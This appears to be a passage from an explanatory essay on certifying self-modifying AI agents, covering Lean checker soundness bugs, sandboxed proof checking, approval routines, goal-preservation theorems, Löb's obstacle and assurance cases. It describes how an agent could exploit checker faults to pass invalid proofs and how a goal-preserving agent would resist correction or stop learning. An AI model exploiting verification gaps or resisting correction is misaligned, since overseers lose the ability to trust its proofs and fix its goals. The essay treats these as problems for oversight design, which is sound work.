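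The other fault was in lean-zip's parser for ZIP archives. The parser reads the size of the contents from the file's header and requests that much memory without comparing it with the size of the actual file. A tiny file whose header gives a size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program, and an attacker could use such a file to deny service to others. The ordinary unzip program makes the comparison and does not crash.

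The crash shows a missing specification, because nobody had proved any theorem about the parser. The designers could fix that by specifying and proving that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains. This would also stop the malicious ZIP file from reaching the overflow. But the overflow itself is a fault in the runtime, which is part of the trusted base, and theorems about lean-zip would not repair it. Any other Lean program that requested too many bytes from the runtime could still trigger it.

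The absence of memory errors in over 100 million runs is impressive, but it is partly due to the language rather than the theorems. Claude, which didn't know that the code was verified, attributed the result to Lean's type system, which rules out many of the errors common in C. The evidence that decompression returns the right file comes from the proof, because the fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors and barely tested for correct output.

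The lean-zip article describes a similar result from 2011, when Yang and colleagues tested the verified C compiler CompCert. They found no bugs in its verified optimisation passes, but some in its unverified front end. Both cases suggest that proofs make the code they cover much more reliable, and that someone looking for faults should start where that code meets everything else.

### The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

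A fault in the trusted base can also make the checker accept a false proof. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a short piece of nonsense as a complete proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but the same trick would make Lean accept any statement, including that a rewrite keeps the vaccine cold.

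The fault was in a function that extracts part of a string. If a program requests one byte at an enormously high position, the function's logical definition returns the empty string, because the text has no such position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean allows a proof to use the result of compiled code. This is called native evaluation, and it can be much faster than doing the calculation in the kernel. One step of the false proof used the logical definition to show that the result was empty, and another used native evaluation to show that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". These two results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

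The kernel worked correctly, but native evaluation adds its result to the proof as an axiom, and the kernel does not check axioms. The fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch between the two versions of the function within five days. Lean 4.34.0 includes both fixes.

Trail of Bits does not report running an independent checker on the proof. According to Lean's manual, such checkers cannot check native evaluation because they don't have Lean's compiler. A reader could still have caught the problem by using Lean to list the proof's axioms. A normal proof uses at most three standard axioms, and this proof had a fourth, whose name includes "native_decide". Designers could therefore reject any certificate that uses a nonstandard axiom, but the agent could then no longer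 use native evaluation, which is faster, in legitimate proofs either.

### Faults in the kernel and the value of a second checker

That summer, people used AI to help find several faults in the kernel itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find one in July. An attacker could exploit that fault only by running code in the same process as the kernel.

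A more serious fault appeared days later. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The kernel is supposed to check every part of a new data type's definition, but it skipped parts that disappeared during an internal conversion. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. nanoda checked the parts the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept them. In the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the fix and told anyone who handles potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

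In the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists further repairs from August, and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove a falsehood, which OpenAI found with its internal models. Each of the three needs a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check an agent's proofs but hardly matter to people who check only their own. The table compares these three and the July fault across nanoda and lean4lean, another checker.

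| Fault in the official system | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel skipped part of a data type's definition | Not affected, but an old version had a separate bug | Affected |
| The kernel's answer to a comparison depended on which comparisons came before | Caught both known exploits | Not stated |
| The kernel failed to reject a term whose type it could not determine | Affected | Believed not affected |
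| A 32-bit counter in the runtime overflowed | Not affected | Not stated, but it runs on the same runtime |

nanoda would have missed the third fault and lean4lean the first, but for every fault at least one of them gives the right answer, if the developers' belief about the third is correct. A proof that had to pass all three checkers would therefore have needed a further bug to get through, as the Collatz disproof did with the old version of nanoda.

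A second checker helps less if it shares code or ideas with the first. Lean4lean has the July fault because its developers copied that part from the official kernel. However, *Lean4Lean* (2024) points out that a checker written in Lean can itself be formally verified, because Lean is designed for both programming and proving. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports on a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from November 2026 that, at about 17 million lines, is too long for any person to read. It argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but less reassuring if an agent can study all the checkers and search for an invalid proof that every one of them accepts.

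### Keeping the trusted base out of the agent's reach

Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, which include proofs from "unaligned AI". A person first writes the theorem in a file that the prover cannot change. Comparator then processes the submitted proof in a sandbox, which should isolate malicious code from the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof as data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem matches the one in the file and runs the proof through Lean's kernel, nanoda or both. Comparator would have stopped the July attack that had to run in the same process as the kernel, but not the Collatz disproof unless the user had also run an up-to-date nanoda.

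According to the manual, a user still has to trust the logic, comparator itself, the sandbox, and the theorem in the file, and to trust that no bug affects every checker at once. The risk from a shared bug is probably small for any one proof, but an agent that submits thousands of proofs has thousands of chances to find one.

Comparator checks proofs, so it doesn't protect the compiler or the runtime. The designers can keep the compiler, runtime and checkers in storage that the agent cannot write to, as some of the systems described earlier do with their checkers and scoring code. The designers would also have to forbid new overrides and compile the rewrite themselves from the source code that the theorem describes. These restrictions prevent the agent from speeding up its own compiler or runtime, which may be where it could save the most.

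People still have to update these tools. When they repair a fault in a checker, they should recheck the certificates it accepted earlier, which is possible only if they kept the proofs. A replacement runtime can also introduce faults that affect code whose proof has not changed.

Ordinary tests remain useful here because they run the compiled program on the actual machine. The vaccine refrigerator's designers could feed the controller simulated readings from 2 to 8 °C before installing the rewrite. The compressor would stay off at 7.5 °C, revealing the one-byte fault.

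## Checking agents that will rewrite themselves again

Suppose the refrigerator's agent installs the rewrite with the 7.5 °C threshold, and a week later the new version proposes another rewrite with a threshold of 9 °C. Whether the second rewrite is installed depends on the routine that approves rewrites. The certificate for the 7.5 °C version proved that the temperature stays between 2 and 8 °C while that version runs. If the same rewrite also installed an approval routine that accepts any program that saves electricity, the certificate was still valid, but nothing stops the 9 °C version from taking over. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, states the general rule that once a revised mechanism selects the successors, guarantees about the old mechanism need checking again.

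A certificate covers later rewrites only if it proves that the new version has both of these properties:

- it keeps the temperature between 2 and 8 °C while it runs
- it hands control only to programs that also have both properties

This definition refers to itself, but designers can unroll it into levels. A program is 0-safe if it keeps the temperature in range while it runs, and (n + 1)-safe if it also hands control only to n-safe programs. The 7.5 °C version with the careless approval routine is 0-safe but not 1-safe. A program that meets the original definition is n-safe for every n.

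### Keeping the approval routine fixed

The simplest solution is to store the approval routine where the agent cannot write to it. The original program meets the specification, and the routine installs only programs that come with a proof that they meet it. By induction, every later version meets the specification.

Each handover also has to be safe. The first rewrite's proof covered this because it held for any starting temperature between 2 and 8 °C, and the designers should require the same of every later proof.

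*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that unconditional protection requires at least an outside boundary. In its model, some sequence of rewrites can alter any region of a program, including a safety rule and the code that enforces it. The argument shows that such a sequence exists, but not that an agent would choose it.

The induction relies on comparing each version with the same fixed standard. Comparing each version only with its predecessor is riskier, because small differences add up. Ten rewrites that each raise the threshold by 0.25 °C take it from 5 to 7.5 °C, but each reviewer sees only one of those increases. A reviewer who approves declared differences should therefore also see how much the new version differs from the original.

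The drawback of a fixed routine is that the agent can't make it faster or give it a stronger logic. If the designers want an agent that can improve any part of itself, as the Gödel machine can, they need to know whether it would try to keep its goal and whether it could establish that a successor will keep it.

### When an agent would keep its utility function

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument about goal preservation into theorems. At each step t, their agent takes an action and receives a percept. Its policy, π, maps the history of actions and percepts so far to the next action. Its utility function, u, assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent sums these numbers over time, weighting each step γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1.

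They define two kinds of self-modification:

- **Policy modification:** each action has two parts, (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁). The first part acts on the world, and the second is the policy that will choose the next action.
- **Utility modification:** each action has the form (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁). The next version then acts optimally according to the utility function uₜ₊₁.

The model lets the agent make any available modification at any step, which is a deliberate exaggeration of the agent's abilities. If an agent with this much freedom keeps its goal, an agent with less freedom should too.

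What the agent does depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Let h be the history up to and including the next percept, and let V^π(h) be the value of the future after h if policy π chooses the actions. The three value functions are:

Hedonistic: E[ uₜ₊₁(h) + γ · V^π(h) ]

Ignorant: E[ uₜ(h) + γ · V^π(h) ]

Realistic: E[ uₜ(h) + γ · V^πₜ₊₁(h) ]

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Ignorant and realistic agents judge the whole future by their current utility function. An ignorant agent predicts the future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions, while a realistic agent accounts for the new policy choosing them.

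For example, suppose the refrigerator's utility is 1 for each minute the sensor reads between 2 and 8 °C and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The old code keeps the reading in range 95% of the time, so its expected discounted total is 0.95 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.5. A rewrite would replace the utility function with one that is always 1. Every action is then equally good, so suppose the new version leaves the compressor off. The reading stays in range for ten more minutes, then leaves it permanently. Under the old utility function, the total is (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9), or about 6.5.

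| Agent | Value of keeping the old code | Value of the rewrite | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9.5 | 10 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 9.5 | 9.5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 9.5 | 6.5 | Rejects |

By Theorem 14, no hedonistic agent can do better than to adopt the utility function that is always 1. Doing so earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ), and no agent can earn more because utility never exceeds 1.

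An ignorant agent is indifferent between successors if utility, the agent's beliefs and all available policies are modification-independent, meaning they don't depend on the record of past modifications (Theorem 15). Two actions that affect the world in the same way but install different successors then have the same value, because the agent calculates value without considering the successor. The agent could therefore damage itself by accident.

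Theorem 16, the positive result, assumes that beliefs and the initial utility function, u₁, are modification-independent, and that the initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function. Under these assumptions, whatever the agent perceives, every later version chooses actions as good by u₁ as those the initial policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the current version acts optimally according to u₁, and a candidate successor would act suboptimally after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so installing this successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping a policy that acts optimally. The current version therefore doesn't install it, and the next version is optimal too. Hibbard showed in 2012 that some optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues' result is more useful for safety because it covers every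 optimal policy, including those that break ties at random.

Theorem 16 applies only to situations the agent's own choices can lead to. If a hardware fault made the controller take an action it had not chosen, a later version might respond badly. The theorem also requires the agent to be exactly optimal and to know what each modification will do, and no real program satisfies these conditions.

Even when all the conditions hold, the agent preserves only u₁, a function of actions and percepts. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by u₁ and acknowledge that this tacitly assumes u₁ "properly captures what we want". They also point out that their theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with its percepts, so every later version of the refrigerator's code could still cool only the sensor.

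### Why an agent cannot trust its own proof system

A realistic agent has to predict what its successor will do. This is hard when the successor is better at finding good actions, which is usually why the agent wants to install it. The agent therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor that doesn't depend on working out every action in advance.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, looked for such a reason in formal logic. They called an agent "tiling" if it can approve successors like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose the present version of the refrigerator's agent acts only when it has a proof, in some formal system F, that the action is safe. It wants to install a successor that follows the same rule with the same F but finds proofs faster. Write □φ for "F proves φ". For any action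 b, the agent reasons as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that if it takes action b, then □safe(b).
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that if the successor takes action b, then b really is safe.
3. Getting from step 1 to step 2 requires □safe(b) → safe(b), which means that if F proves b is safe, then b is safe.

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, blocks step 3, although the step looks trivial. By this theorem, if F proves □φ → φ, then F also proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement. The agent can therefore complete step 3 only for actions that it can prove safe by itself, so it would have to do the successor's work first.

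Löb's theorem has a short proof. F can express a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → φ. In words, L means "if F proves this sentence, then φ". Suppose F proves □φ → φ. Then F can argue as follows:

1. By the definition of L, L → (□L → φ).
2. F can prove that it has proved step 1, so □(L → (□L → φ)).
3. If F proves an implication and its first part, it also proves the second part, so □L → □(□L → φ), and therefore □L → (□□L → □φ).
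4. Whatever F proves, it can prove that it proves, so □L → □□L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give □L → □φ.
6. With the supposition □φ → φ, this becomes □L → φ.
7. Step 6 is what L means, so F has proved L.
8. F can prove that it has proved L, so □L, and step 6 then gives φ.

Adding □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ doesn't help, because F would then prove every φ. For example, it would prove both that leaving the compressor off for a week is safe and that it isn't safe.

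The trap can be hard to see in an approval rule. Suppose the designers want the agent to be able to rely on earlier proofs, so they call a rewrite acceptable if it is safe or if F proves that it is acceptable. This definition implies that if F proves a rewrite acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, F therefore proves that every rewrite is acceptable, including the one with the 9 °C threshold.

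The problem also arises in logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard ones become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, because they allow the same steps as the proof above. It proposes two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency.

Löb's theorem doesn't affect how the controller runs the refrigerator's compressor, because the controller compares a reading with a threshold and doesn't look for proofs before it acts. The agent can prove directly that this rule is safe for every reading. The theorem matters only for the routine that approves further rewrites, and using a fixed routine outside the agent avoids the problem there too. The designers include that routine in the trusted base, so the agent never has to prove that it is reliable. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems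 that verify their own soundness* (2013), a response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, also suggests restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite.

### Partial solutions in logic

If the agent must be able to replace the approval routine, it can use a hierarchy of proof systems. F₁ is F₀ with the added principle that F₀'s proofs are reliable, F₂ does the same for F₁, and so on. This is consistent because each system assumes the reliability only of the one below it. An agent that uses F₁₀ can approve a successor that uses F₉, but after ten such rewrites it has reached F₀ and can approve no more. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. Starting at an infinite level doesn't remove this limit, because any descending sequence of levels ends after finitely many steps.

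Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid running out. One reverses the ladder, so that F₀ trusts F₁, F₁ trusts F₂, and so on forever. The simplest version is inconsistent, because F₀ can show that F₁ proves everything F₀ does, and so F₀ trusts itself. They prevent this by having level n trust the next level only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. F₀ can check this condition for any particular number but can't prove it for all of them. The result is consistent, and the agent can approve successors indefinitely. However, F₀ proves that set theory contains a contradiction, which almost all mathematicians believe to be false.

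The other way introduces a number k whose value the proof system leaves unspecified. If the successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, and k is greater than 0, the present version may conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. People outside the system can see that k could be as large as they like, so the guarantee can last for any finite number of steps. But it isn't clear what k would represent in a real agent.

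Both sets of beliefs show that the obstacle isn't absolute, but neither is a good one for a machine that someone wants to rely on.

### Tiling with probabilities

Löb's theorem applies to proofs, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* makes the related suggestion that a system could plausibly trust itself if it estimates quantities from arguments that later arguments can overturn. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, built on Armstrong's observation and proved tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

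Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. For example, someone who can predict the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for $10. On tails, they pay it $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the flip, committing to pay is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on average. An ordinary agent that sees heads would refuse, because paying can then only lose it money, so before the flip it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent already pays on heads, so it doesn't need the rewrite.

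One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if the world is fair, meaning that expected utility depends only on how the agent behaves and not on how it produces that behaviour. Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves the same way without modifying itself, and in a fair world the two have equal expected utility.

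They consider this result unsatisfying because an agent that has planned every response in advance isn't trusting anyone. Their main theorem is about UDT 1.0, which chooses each action when it comes up and doesn't know in advance what it will choose later. Given five assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a modification |
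| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a response is worth the same as taking the same outward action and giving that response anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects the response that its own calculation picks to be worth at least as much as the best one it could name now |
| Action coordination | The response that is best by itself is also part of the best combination of actions |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though not which actions that will produce |

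Suppose a modification would force the refrigerator to run the compressor at 7 °C. By the fairness assumption, this is worth the same as running it at 7 °C without the modification. That can't be worth more than the best response to 7 °C, and the other assumptions imply that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as that response. The agent therefore gains nothing by forcing the response now.

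The coordination assumption excludes cases in which the agent would have a good reason to modify itself. Suppose an agent has to press either a green or a red button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent using UDT 1.0 presses red if it believes it will press red the other time. A modification that forced the other choice to be green would let it get $10 instead of $5.

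Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and the limits on self-modification severe. They also consider faith in joint argmax a strong assumption, like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Real rewrites usually change many responses at once and leave the next version free to rewrite itself again, so the theorem is far from covering them.

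*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an anonymous working document from 2026, says the theorem requires a coherent prior and logical omniscience. A coherent prior is initial probabilities that obey the laws of probability, and a logically omniscient agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The document first weakens faith in joint argmax by allowing the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε. No modification then looks better than the best alternative by more than ε. The document also argues that if the agent learns from experience in the right way, its average error tends to zero.

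An agent's average error can shrink to zero even if the agent never stops making errors. For example, an agent that makes an error of size 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on makes seven errors in the first million rounds, an average of 0.000007 per round. A single error may be enough to install a bad rewrite that the agent can't undo.

The document needs a further condition, which has three versions. The first requires that the agent's present action doesn't affect the probability of its later actions. The second is weaker and drops this requirement, but may leave the agent with a policy that isn't the best overall. The third requires the agent to keep trying every combination of its ordinary actions, though less and less often. For the refrigerator, some of those combinations would spoil the vaccine. Everitt and colleagues also warn that exploring usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic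 agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

### Whether undecidability rules out verified rewriting

Some researchers argue that no method could certify a self-modifying agent, because the task is provably impossible. Their argument starts from Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

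The refrigerator example illustrates why. For any program p, we can write a controller that runs the old code and also carries out one more step of p every minute. If p ever finishes, the controller turns the compressor off for good. With unlimited memory, this controller keeps the vaccine cold forever only if p never finishes. An algorithm that could decide whether any given controller is safe could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

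Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to rewriting. A computable procedure Φ turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). His Theorem 7 states that no algorithm can decide for which programs the following is true:

x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe

The theorem makes three assumptions:

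- What Φ(x) computes depends only on what x computes, and not on how someone wrote x.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never gives an answer is unsafe, and so is the next version that Φ makes from it.

The first assumption makes the condition a property of what x computes. The other two ensure that some programs have this property and others don't, so Rice's theorem applies.

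From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if the present version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. Lasting certification would then be possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. The conclusion doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input. The next version, Φ(x), answers only when the input is 0, so it is always unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. Theorem 7 still holds in this example, but only because no algorithm can decide whether the present version is safe, which his conclusion assumes is already known.

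A weaker conclusion is correct, namely that for some ways of rewriting, no general method can predict whether the new version will always answer. Suppose the rewriting procedure Φ takes the present program's answer to input 0, treats it as the number of another program, and makes a new version that runs that program to the end before it answers anything. Even if the present version is safe, predicting whether the new version always answers then requires deciding whether an arbitrary program finishes, which no general method can do.

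The designers can avoid this by accepting only rewrites that come with a proof. They then need a checker that is right whenever it accepts, even if it rejects some safe rewrites, rather than an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. If p never finishes but nobody can prove that, the checker rejects the controller that runs p alongside the old code, even though the controller is safe. The clinic then keeps its old code and loses only a possible improvement.

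Gumbau Mezquita raises three objections to this reply. The first is that the agent would lose safe actions whose proofs are too complex, which is true and is the method's real drawback. The second is that the system would have to halt while the checker works. It usually wouldn't, because the old code can keep running the refrigerator until the checker has finished. The third is that nothing guarantees that the repeated checks are correct in general. If the trusted base works, though, any proof the checker accepts is correct. Rice's theorem gives no reason to doubt this, because it applies only to algorithms that must decide every case.

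He also proved that for any verifier that examines a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs, someone can build a sequence of programs that behave well on those inputs and badly on others. This limit applies to testing but not to a proof that covers every input, like the one about Hoare's division program.

He also argues that having one AI supervise another leads to an endless regress, because each supervisor is a self-modifying system that needs its own supervisor. A proof checker can be a small program that never changes, so the regress can stop there. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies undecidability in self-improvement that must pass verification, and describes the Gödel machine as a "proof-carrying gate". But the Gödel machine can rewrite its own gate, so it needs a reason to trust the replacement. If the agent can't rewrite the gate, undecidability limits which improvements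 pass but doesn't make the accepted proofs less reliable.

### If every version kept the specification

Even if researchers overcame all these obstacles, so that agents could trust their successors and find a proof for every safe rewrite, the proofs would guarantee only that the refrigerator's thousandth version keeps every vial inside between 2 and 8 °C. That version might still refuse every delivery, because the specification allows it.

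A long chain of rewrites also gives the agent more chances to lose a benefit that nobody wrote into the specification, such as accepting deliveries. Suppose every rewrite is proven to meet the specification, but each has a 1% chance of dropping that benefit, and no later rewrite restores it. The chance that the benefit survives 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and after 300 rewrites it is about 5%.

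Later versions are also likely to be better at exploiting a mistake in the objective. *The Self-Improvement Problem* cites work from 2022 showing that a sufficiently capable policy can typically exploit a proxy reward. Everitt and colleagues write that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation" if the original utility function is bad.

Preserving the objective can make a mistake harder to correct. If the designers discover that u₁ is wrong and try to replace it, a realistic agent would resist, because it predicts that the corrected version will score lower on u₁. It rejects harmful rewrites for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that learn what people want by updating u₁. Such an agent would have an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

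The designers could specify that every version must install any correction the clinic signs. A reliable chain of proofs would preserve that requirement just as well as it preserves the temperature limits, including any mistake in how the requirement defines "the clinic" or "sign".

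## Deciding whether to accept a verified rewrite

After all these checks, a reviewer still has to decide whether to install the rewrite. Engineers in dangerous industries make similar decisions on evidence that ranges from proofs to opinions, and many present that evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, quotes a standard definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. An assurance case makes the same kind of argument for any critical property, such as security or, here, keeping a goal.

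*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a strict version of the method. A top claim states the property. Each step of the argument derives a claim from sub-claims that must together imply it, and the lowest sub-claims rest on evidence or explicit assumptions. A step can have a side-claim, which states the condition under which its sub-claims are enough. For example, if engineers divide a safety claim by hazard, the side-claim is that they have found all the hazards.

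For the refrigerator, the top claim is that, once the rewrite is running, the agent will still serve the clinic's goal of having usable vaccine. The table shows seven sub-claims and what the reviewer found for the rewrite with the 7.5 °C threshold, assuming the designers have repaired the one-byte fault and stored the approval routine where the agent cannot write to it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it admits | Finding for the 7.5 °C rewrite |
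|---|---|---|
| The code meets the specification if the assumptions hold | Proof | True |
| Meeting the specification serves the goal | Examples shown to the clinic's staff, and their judgement | Doubtful in general, because the specification doesn't mention stock or expiry dates |
| The rewrite keeps the old code's unwritten benefits | Proof of a declared difference, then judgement of that difference | False: it leaves less time to act in a power cut |
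| The specification's terms refer to the same things | Comparison of definitions, and measurement | True, but only if no vial is warmer than the reading |
| The environment assumptions are true | Measurement | False when someone opens the door |
| The checker, compiler, runtime and hardware work | A second checker, and tests on the actual machine | No fault found since the repair |
| Later rewrites will face the same checks | Inspection of what the agent can change, or proof | True |

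The side-claim is that the rewrite could not cause the clinic to lose its vaccine in any other way. Only human judgement can support that claim. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) warns that such judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. Reviewers who use the method therefore look for defeaters, which are specific doubts about specific claims. "A nurse may hold the door open" is a defeater for the fifth sub-claim. Someone has to refute each defeater or show that the remaining risk is too small to matter.

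### What verification can certify

In an assurance case, a proof about code supports a single sub-claim, "source code x satisfies specification y". That sub-claim can cover a great deal:

- **Stated invariants:** the temperature in the model stays between 2 and 8 °C.
- **Absence of whole classes of faults:** the program never divides by zero or reads outside its own memory.
- **Conformance for every modelled input:** the result holds for any leakage from 0 to 0.5 °C a minute, including combinations nobody would think to test.
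- **Resource bounds:** the program uses at most a fixed amount of memory and decides within a second of each reading, given a model of the processor's timing.
- **Relations between versions:** the new code issues the same commands as the old except for readings from 5 °C to just below 7.5 °C.

Proof cannot establish that the clinic wants what the specification requires, that the temperature in the model matches the temperature of the vials, that nurses shut the door, or that the list of sub-claims is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Cliff Jones, a pioneer of formal specification, who wrote that whether a specification does something useful "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument".

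One of the measures they use to weigh evidence makes this limit precise. It comes from British codebreaking in the Second World War. For a claim C and evidence E, the weight is

log( P(E | C) / P(E | not C) )

If an agent can find a proof about as easily for a faulty specification as for a good one, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the weight of evidence is about 0, so the checker's acceptance of the certificate is almost no evidence that the specification expresses the goal. The weight can even be negative, because a faulty specification may allow a program that refuses deliveries, which is easier to verify than one that accepts them. Showing the staff example outcomes can provide better evidence. If they would approve the examples with probability 90% when the specification is right and 30% when it is wrong, their approval triples the odds that it is right.

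Accurate evidence can also fail to support the claim someone draws from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning planes and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that this was not a reason to armour the fuselage, because the count left out planes that had not returned, and planes hit in the engines more often crashed. The clinic's records of cold vaccine are similarly poor evidence for the leakage figure.

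### The verdict on the refrigerator

The reviewer should reject the 7.5 °C rewrite. Its certificate is valid, but the fifth sub-claim is false, and the cabinet exceeds 8 °C within two minutes of someone opening the door.

The third sub-claim fails too. The old code kept the cabinet at or below 5.5 °C, so if the cabinet warms by 0.5 °C a minute in a power cut, it takes at least five minutes to reach 8 °C. The specification didn't require those five minutes, so the rewrite can leave the cabinet just below 8 °C when the power fails, which gives the staff no time to move the vaccine.

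A threshold of 5.5 °C would be acceptable on three conditions:

- The clinic fits a spring that shuts the door within a minute, and the staff then leave it shut for at least another minute.
- Engineers measure the vials and find none more than 0.5 °C warmer than the reading.
- The staff accept having four minutes in a power cut instead of five.

In the worst case, someone opens the door when the cabinet is just below 5.5 °C and the compressor has just stayed off. The temperature rises by 2 °C in a minute, to just below 7.5 °C, which leaves 0.5 °C for the difference between the vials and the reading. The agent would have to submit a new certificate that uses these figures. The rewrite would also save less electricity, because it would raise the threshold by 0.5 °C instead of 2.5 °C, and the clinic might reasonably decide to keep the old code.

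The missing requirement for stock doesn't block this rewrite, because the proof of the declared difference shows that the agent handles deliveries as before. But if the agent proposes any change to deliveries, the reviewer should ask for a new specification before looking at the proof.

This case is easy to review because only one number changed. Bloomfield and Rushby think justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, which will be hard to achieve for an agent that has rewritten itself many times. Even without self-modification, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that assurance cases that had worked well for traditional systems were working poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

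### How doubts combine in one decision

Suppose the reviewer thinks the 5.5 °C version meets its conditions, and puts the remaining doubt about the seven sub-claims, in the order of the table, at 0.1%, 3%, 1%, 0.5%, 2%, 0.3% and 0.1%. If the top claim follows whenever all seven are true, then

doubt in the top claim ≤ sum of the doubts in the sub-claims

The doubts here sum to 7%, plus any doubt about the side-claim. This bound holds even if the doubts are not independent. Making the proof perfect would reduce the 7% to 6.9%, whereas halving the doubt about the specification would reduce it to 5.5%.

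In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend this sum of doubts for every argument, because it gives very low confidence when the argument has many steps. They revisit an AI safety case that claims developers will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developers have to detect the problem, revise the safety case and shut the function down, and Barrett and colleagues had put their confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the sum leaves no confidence. Multiplying the three figures gives 21.8%, which is exact here because each figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

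If two kinds of evidence for a claim are independent, the remaining doubt is the product of their separate doubts. For example, if testing leaves a 5% doubt and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, leaves 10%, together they leave 0.5%. But the independence also needs justification. If confidence in it is only 90%, overall confidence falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%, lower than with either kind of evidence alone.

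All these percentages are judgements. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to AI, notes that their absolute values have little significance. They are useful for comparing two versions of an argument or deciding what to check next, so the finding that the specification is the largest source of doubt is more trustworthy than the 7% figure.

### How risk accumulates over many rewrites

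If each accepted rewrite again has a 1% chance of losing the goal, independently of the others, the chance of losing it within 50 rewrites is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

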